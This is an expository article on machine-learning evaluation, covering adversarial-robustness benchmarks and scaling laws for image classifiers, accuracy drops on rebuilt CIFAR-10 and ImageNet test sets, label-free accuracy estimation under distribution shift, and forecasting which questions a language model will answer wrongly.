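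In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues tested a group of recent defences with attacks designed to get around gradient masking, and most lost most of their claimed robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) responded with rules for testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Evaluators should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except random numbers drawn afresh for each image, and should design attacks specifically for that defence. Designers of later defences often tried to do this, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated many of these defences with better-adapted attacks.

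The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and one uses no gradients. *RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard of that name, cites a large study in which AutoAttack gave a more accurate result than the original paper for almost every defence. A late 2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists four published defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. A network with no defence scored 0%, and an early adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues scored 44.04%.

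RobustBench tests every network with the same attack so that people can compare the networks' scores. It generally excludes networks that lack usable gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimization problem for each image, because these features often obstruct attacks without making a network robust. RobustBench also invites people to submit stronger attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

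Weak attacks overstate robustness by varying amounts, so no fixed correction works for all of them. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under their 40-step PGD attack tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. But *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack for one of its methods.

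Large overestimates of robustness also still occur. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced the robust accuracy of one new defence on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report understated the defence's robustness because a bug let the attack change images by ten times the allowed amount.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

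The best scores on RobustBench rose quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Much of the later progress came from larger networks and from training on millions of synthetic images. To see how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million images from seven synthetic sources. They measured the quality of each source by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where 0 is a perfect score.

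Their main scaling law predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the images. The researchers fitted most of the constants to 40 runs on their best source and used three other sources to fit the effect of quality. The formula then accurately predicted the loss of networks trained on two sources they had left out.

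The second of these tests was harder because its source had an FID of 14.26, about twice the worst value used for fitting, while the first source's FID of 1.76 was between two of the values used. The formula fitted poorly when the researchers included their lowest-quality source, with an FID of 35.54, so they developed a more complicated formula that covered all seven sources. The two formulas give similar estimates of $E$ for perfect images, 0.48 and 0.52.

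The scaling laws also indicated that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With about the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The largest run processed 500 million training images and reached 73.71%. That network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary networks get nearly 100%.

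Even with an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images, the main scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their record run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to almost a billion times the compute of the largest experiment. It also assumes that training methods and architectures stay the same.

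### Images that no longer fit their labels

The 90% limit might come from a flaw in the formula, or some attacked images might have no correct answer. To find out, three members of the team classified the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. They got about 64% right on average, around 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

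The people's average error of roughly 10% includes both ordinary mistakes and images that had really changed. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-4, a commercial AI model, classify the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. Some showed no clear object. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39% of the invalid images, and some of these appeared to show the wrong class clearly. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

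These results show that the 8/255 rule sometimes allows changes that alter what a picture depicts, so keeping the original answer is not always correct. The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence, because the study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and the attack searched for changes that fooled the network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for people does not estimate how well they would do if attacked directly. An attack designed for people might make more of the images ambiguous, and attacks on a different network might spoil different images.

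### Has the forecast held?

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first. A variant called MeanSparse, which suppresses small, common variations in the network's internal values, had seemed more robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the suppression step then reduced its score to 73.10%, below the original network's. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack, below the best-known figure of 42.66% for the network it modified.

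Some recent papers still use the higher number. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks networks by their AutoAttack score and gives 75.28% as the highest for the 8/255 test. It covers 98 RobustBench networks for this test, none published after 2024, so the leaderboard contains no later, larger run that could test the scaling law. Two years without a higher score are consistent with the slow progress the law predicts, but they would also be consistent with fewer people trying.

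Bunzel also estimated how much robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 networks averaged 87.49% on these images, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust networks averaged 93.65%.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

Resisting every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value guarantees little about other changes. A network that does so also resists every change with a total length below 8/255, or about 0.03, but a longer change can be concentrated in a few pixels and exceed the per-pixel limit. Carlini and colleagues think that a network vulnerable to small pixel changes will almost certainly be vulnerable to more realistic attackers, but that resisting small changes does not imply resisting those attackers.

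Larger models may, on average, better resist several kinds of changes to images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models on six tests, which included random changes, masks, added objects and corrupted photographs. The average rate at which the changes fooled a model fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Because this is an average over six tests, larger models could still do worse on some of them.

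Changes not designed to fool the network can even reverse the ranking. In another example in the software guide on Ecosyste.ms, four networks classified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy over the full set of artificial corruptions, including fog.

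## New test sets and the drop in accuracy

Image classifiers also lose accuracy on new, unaltered photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, but its old score predicted its new one well. Later work found the same pattern under many other distribution shifts, which are differences between the source of the training and test data and the source of the inputs a classifier receives in use. Under some shifts, however, the old score barely predicts the new one.

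### Rebuilding two test sets

The CIFAR-10 images came from a larger collection called Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues took new images from the same collection, matching the original mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team then followed the original labellers' instructions, and the resulting test set had 2,000 images.

For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the pictures that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share who selected it. The team mixed original ImageNet pictures in with the candidates to measure selection frequencies for both. They then chose ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals.

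These are some of the results:

| Test set | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
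| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Random features and Fisher vectors are methods that people used before convolutional networks became standard. The new accuracies have a sampling error of only about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the drops. Recht and colleagues equate the drop for the best ImageNet network to about five years of progress.

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first place to third on ImageNet, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.

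The later networks' lead over earlier ones grew on the new images, which is evidence against adaptive overfitting. Researchers had tuned their networks on the two original test sets for almost a decade. If the later networks had scored higher because of quirks in the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of the test sets could still have inflated every score by a similar amount.

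### How much of the drop came from choosing the images

Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing pictures:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
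| Take the highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers also reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate of the convolutional networks they tested that did better than AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching rule had made the new pictures harder than intended, because ten workers give only a noisy measurement of how clear a picture is. Suppose that 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 50% would select an ambiguous one, and that 80% of the original pictures are clear but 20% of the unfiltered candidates are. Among pictures that eight out of ten workers selected, about 95% of the originals would then be clear, compared with 52% of the candidates.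 Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 80%, but their true averages are 88% for the originals and 71% for the candidates.

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed pictures from both test sets to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. They estimate that this difference accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) unexplained. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original ten workers per picture, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noisy measurements caused it.

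Another explanation for the drop is that the score counts only one class as correct for each picture. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of the new ImageNet pictures have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that pictures with more than one valid label are more common in the new set than in the old one, and attributes a substantial part of the drop to them. The two explanations may overlap, because fewer workers may select a picture for any single class when it shows several objects.

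If these explanations are right, the networks are less fragile than the drop in accuracy suggests. But the explanations don't make the drop easier to predict. Recht and colleagues had measured the difficulty of both sets beforehand and had no reason to expect a fall of 12 points.

### Forecasting a new score from an old one

A straight line fits the CIFAR-10 scores fairly well, but it can't hold for every classifier. The fitted line gives a classifier that guesses among ten classes an accuracy of −56% on the new images. Recht and colleagues got a better fit with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the same function that appears in the certificates from random noise. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the line never leaves the possible range:

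$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v$$

Suppose we have tested only AlexNet and ResNet-152 on the new ImageNet pictures and want to forecast the accuracy of PNASNet. The transform turns AlexNet's scores of 56.5% and 44.0% into 0.164 and −0.151, and ResNet-152's scores of 78.3% and 67.0% into 0.782 and 0.440. The line through these two points has $u = 0.955$ and $v = -0.307$. PNASNet's old accuracy of 82.9% becomes 0.950, so the forecast is

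$$0.955 \times 0.950 - 0.307 = 0.600, \qquad \Phi(0.600) = 72.6\%$$

The measured accuracy was 72.2%. The same line predicts an accuracy of about 25% for Fisher vectors, close to the measured 24.1%. A straight line through the untransformed scores predicts 21.4%.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $t$, and a classifier with skill $s$ gets it right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $c$, the classifier's accuracy is

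$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{c^2+1}}\right)$$

After the transform, accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of skill, so the accuracies on two such sets are linearly related. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is negative. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since nobody has shown that each real picture has a difficulty that is the same for every classifier.

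Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models and made about 100,000 evaluations. The $R^2$ in this table is the share of the variation in the transformed new scores that the line accounts for:

| Original data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.995 | 1,060 |
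| CIFAR-10 | Images from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

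On CIFAR-10, changing the architecture, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line but rarely off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images, lay on the same line as deep networks. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, including the two rebuilt test sets, the line predicts new accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on the original data.

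To make such a forecast, someone must first label new images and test a few existing models on them, because the old test set is not enough to determine $u$ or $v$. The line is therefore most useful for forecasting how the next model will do under a shift that people have already measured, and it can't forecast the size of the drop under an unfamiliar shift.

The line is also a pattern found in trained models, not a mathematical necessity. If half of ResNet-152's answers were replaced with random guesses, its accuracy would fall to 39.2% on the old pictures and about 33.6% on the new ones, where the line above predicts 28.5%.

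### Where the line weakens

Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise had the same strength in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images.

They explain the difference with a problem in which a line provably appears. The two classes have average images $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. The shift multiplies the average images by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and it also moves the averages a distance $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier whose list of weights $\theta$ has length 1,

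$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%.

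The argument fails if the original noise is stronger in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise to all of them. Two classifiers with the same old accuracy may rely on different directions, and the one that relies on directions with less original noise loses more accuracy. The argument also fails if someone chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the classifier, which is why deliberately chosen changes don't follow the line.

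Pretraining, or training a network on other data first, can also move networks off the line, because those data may contain information about the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 followed a different line, with smaller drops in accuracy. For the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a separate line even after further training on the task.

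### Equal on the test, unequal elsewhere

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new test images in Camelyon17, a set of small images of lymph-node tissue in which the classifier must detect tumours. The training images came from three hospitals and the new test images from another, where different staining and imaging changed how the tissue looked. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The models differed in architecture and in random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the seed cannot be the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably.

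In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the ordinary test set but behave differently on other inputs. Networks that differ only in their random seed can have the same test accuracy but score differently on stress tests, which measure performance under a particular change in the inputs.

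Suppose that in one hospital's training data, every tumour has irregular cells and a dark stain, and all healthy tissue has regular cells and a pale stain. One network learns to use the cells and another the stain. Both score 100% on images from that hospital, so they could not be told apart with an ordinary test set from there, however large. At a new hospital, where stain is unrelated to disease, the first network still scores 100% but the second scores 50%.

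### When better networks do worse

Fitting noisy labels can make the line slope downward, so that networks with higher accuracy on the original source tend to do worse on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed this first with coloured MNIST digits. The label recorded whether a digit was below 5, and the colour usually matched the label. They made some training labels wrong and trained each network until it fitted all of the training labels. They tested the networks on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, old and new accuracy rose together, but with more noise, new accuracy fell as old accuracy rose.

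The second experiment used more than 400 networks trained to recognise buildings and land use in satellite images. Sanyal and colleagues selected the training images so that geographic region helped predict the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Networks that fitted all the noisy labels showed the reversed pattern. The usual pattern returned without label noise, and appeared in a weaker form when networks trained on noisy labels did not fit all of them.

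The explanation builds on the theory of benign overfitting, in which a model stores wrong labels in features that hardly affect its average error. Suppose a linear classifier is wrong whenever an input's score is below zero, and its useful feature adds 1 to every score. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant features, which vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Together, these features add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the classifier gets only about 2.3% of inputs wrong. If a shift moves each irrelevant feature by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, the average score drops by 1.5 to −0.5, and the error rises to about 84%.

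More data can make this worse, since a fixed rate of label noise produces more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised accuracy on the original source but, when some labels were wrong, lowered it after the shift. This reversal requires the shift to oppose the classifier's weights, and it faded in the simulations as the two became less opposed. It also requires a large amount of label noise and a network that fits nearly all of it, which may explain why Miller and colleagues did not see the reversal on standard datasets.

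### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels for new data are often expensive, while the inputs are easy to collect. One way to use unlabeled inputs is to train the same architecture twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and count how often the two networks disagree on new images. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that this disagreement rate is close to the test error. An earlier version of the method, by Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal, needed a separate training set for each network.

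The disagreement rate and the error rate match if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Consider all the images that 80% of training runs would call a cat and 20% a dog. The group is calibrated if 80% of these images are cats and the rest are dogs. Two runs then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A single run is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, which is also 0.68, so disagreement and error are both 32%. But if only 60% of the images are cats, the error is 44% while the disagreement is still 32%.

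Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most need the estimate. They add that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance under shift, found that calibration failed on two shifted datasets. Agreement still ranked accuracies well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. These results don't show that disagreement still equals the error, because a ranking can be good even when every individual estimate is far off.

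A second method uses many networks to correct for the shift. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of networks agree on new data against how often they agree on the original data. When the networks' accuracies on the two datasets lie on a line after the probit transform, their agreement rates usually do too, with nearly the same slope and offset. One can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the original data. If the slope is 0.9 and the offset −0.3, a network with 90% accuracy on the original data should score about 80% on the new data.

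The method requires agreement and accuracy to follow the same line. Anyone can check without labels whether agreement lies on a line, and if it doesn't, accuracy may not either. But a close fit to a line for agreement doesn't prove that accuracy follows the same one, and Baek and colleagues do not claim that it always does.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy on new images using only one network and its confidence in each answer. Suppose the network gets 80% of labelled images from the original source right. We choose a threshold that its confidence exceeds on 80% of those images. If its confidence exceeds the same threshold on 65% of the new images, we estimate its accuracy on them at 65%. In the paper's experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It works if the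 share of images above the threshold still matches the share of correct answers after the shift, and it overestimates accuracy if the network becomes confident in wrong answers.

### Why every such estimate needs an assumption

The simplified hospital example shows that unlabelled data alone can't determine a network's accuracy. Suppose all four combinations of regular or irregular cells and pale or dark stain are equally common at the new hospital, and we want to know the accuracy of the network that uses the cells. The network scores 100% if the cells determine whether there is a tumour and 50% if the stain does, and the unlabelled data would be the same in both cases.

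Both worlds have the same labelled images from the first hospital and the same unlabelled images from the second. Any method that uses only these data and the network must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. Adding more images or training more networks on the same data wouldn't help. The argument resembles the one Gastpar and colleagues used against universally tight bounds, but here the unknown is the rule connecting inputs to labels.

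A pathologist could rule out the second world, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the data. Each of the three methods relies on an assumption instead. Disagreement, for example, relies on different training runs making different mistakes. If every run learned to use the stain, the networks would agree on every image at the new hospital and the estimated error would be zero, even though the true error in the first world would be 50%.

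*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares large pretrained networks that classify white blood cells when the way laboratories produce the images changes. Accuracy on the original kind of image was a poor guide to performance after the change, with an average correlation of 0.27. An estimate based on agreement reached 0.88, and one based on how evenly a network's answers are spread over the classes reached 0.89. But these tests used equal numbers of each cell type, and the second estimate assumes such a balance. It failed consistently when the proportions were uneven, because an accurate network's answers should then be uneven too. The comparison did not test agreement under uneven proportions.

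### Newer tests of vision and language models

Model rankings have also stayed mostly stable under some larger changes of dataset. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews two replacements for ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot, and reports large drops in accuracy but few changes in ranking. For ImageNot, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt retrained six well-known architectures from scratch and found that the improvements from one to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. Because the networks were trained on the new data, this result concerns the ranking of architectures.

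The evidence is more mixed for vision-language models, which answer questions about images or videos in words. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7% on familiar kinds of image, 74.9% on an easier set of unfamiliar ones, and 58.9% on a harder set. A Gemini model scored higher than GPT-4o on the easier set (77.3%) but lower on the harder one (57.0%), so their ranking depended on the test set.

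Models with similar accuracy can also lose different amounts of it under a shift. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scored eight models on how well each step of their reasoning matched what was visible. Among models whose ordinary accuracies were within one point of each other, those with the higher score lost 4% to 7% less under a shift. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between this score and the accuracy that models kept was 0.83. This suggests that checking how a model reaches its answers can provide information that its accuracy doesn't. But the 24 results behind the correlation come from only eight models, so they are not independent.

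## Predicting which questions a language model will get wrong

An accuracy estimate for a whole dataset doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even one known to be very easy. With a forecast for each question, people could send the ones the model is likely to get wrong to an expert or a stronger model. Researchers have tried to make such forecasts from the question itself, the model's stated confidence and its internal activity.

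### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster here is any method that gives each question a probability that the model will answer it correctly. The forecaster is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the model is right. For example, the model should correctly answer 70% of the questions given a probability of 70%. The forecaster discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the questions the model gets right than to those the model gets wrong.

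Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Forecaster A gives the model an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the 20 errors from the correct answers. Forecaster B gives the model a 95% chance on 80 of the questions, and the model gets 76 of them right. B gives it a 20% chance on the other 20, and the model gets four of them right. B is also perfectly calibrated, and 16 of the 20 errors are among the questions with a 20% forecast.

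The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with ties counting as half. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs in the example. B ranks 1,216 of them correctly and ties on 368, so its AUROC is

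$$\frac{1{,}216 + 184}{1{,}600} = 0.875$$

A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A forecaster that gave 2% to every question the model got right and 1% to every other question would have a perfect AUROC of 1, though its probabilities would be far too low. The expected calibration error measures this kind of mistake. It groups similar forecasts together and averages the difference between the forecast and the actual success rate. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower Brier scores are better, and A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.07.

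### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues predict a model's success on a question from 19 ratings of that question. Eighteen of the ratings measure the question's demands, on scales from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven demands concern abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorized a common one) and volume. Volume matters because ten easy additions in one question take no more arithmetical skill than one, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. The nineteenth rating is how hard the answer is to guess.

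Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on scales such as logical reasoning, and they compared its ratings with people's. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers kept only the questions rated no higher on any other scale. They fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level and found the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning therefore gets about half of the level-4 questions wrong.

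A model's abilities together form its ability profile, which can help explain a failure. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand is well above the model's ability on that scale. Zhou and colleagues made the actual forecasts with a separate random forest for each model, trained on the 19 ratings and that model's results.

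They compared this forecaster with two others that use the question's text. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each model, while the forecaster based on demands took four seconds to train once the ratings existed.

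The table gives the average AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions tested | Demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
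| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model discriminates as well as the ratings do. The ratings are clearly better on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embeddings do slightly worse than chance.

Even with the ratings, some models were much harder to predict on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 to 0.826, but for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues suggest that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and contain too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. They expect more varied questions to bring the AUROC back up but haven't tested this.

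Some failures may be impossible to forecast from any description of the question. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) list possible reasons, including lucky guesses, memorized answers, randomness in the models and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. If a model guesses at random among four options, the best possible forecast is a 25% chance of a correct answer, which can't separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

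Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks is a different measure. GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71.3% accurate but would have had an AUROC of 0.5.

### How many questions can people safely hand over?

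A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a language model and its forecaster as a pair. Users choose the highest error rate they will tolerate, then accept only questions whose forecast chance of a correct answer is above some threshold. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions they can accept this way while keeping the error rate within their limit.

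In the example of 100 questions, suppose users tolerate an error rate of 10%. With forecaster B, they can accept the model's answers to the 80 questions rated at 95%, since only 5% of these are wrong. With forecaster A, they must accept all the answers or none, and accepting all gives an error rate of 20%. The region therefore covers 80% of the questions with B and none with A, although the language model is the same.

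Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They trained 12 simple forecasters for each model, using four ways of turning text into numbers and three kinds of classifier. Most of the 492 model-forecaster pairs discriminated little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. Some of the best pairs had a large region at a 20% error tolerance, which is unsurprising because the best language model was already 75% accurate. The regions shrank sharply at 10% and were close to zero below 5%. Forecasters like these are therefore no help with failures that occur once in a billion questions.

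The regions were also smaller when the researchers tested the forecasters on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 questions from different tasks. The best pairs there differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so a good result on one benchmark was a poor guide to which pair to use on another.

These AUROCs are much lower than the 0.805 that Zhou and colleagues got from word embeddings on familiar tasks. One likely reason is that their questions came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. If a model gets 90% of the questions right on one benchmark and 30% on another of equal size, a forecaster that uses only which benchmark a question came from has an AUROC of about 0.81, even though it gives every question in a benchmark the same score. Reliance on differences between benchmarks would also explain why the embeddings failed on new ones. The demand ratings may get some of their AUROC on familiar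 tasks in the same way, but their results on new benchmarks show that they contain more general information.

### Asking the model or reading its internal activity

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. In one prompt from *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a model must rate its confidence from 1 to 10 and then either answer or abstain. *RPRA* (2026) had models predict the score that another language model, acting as a judge, would give their answers. The models' success varied widely between datasets. Reasoning models often predicted better, while smaller models typically did no better than random guessing.

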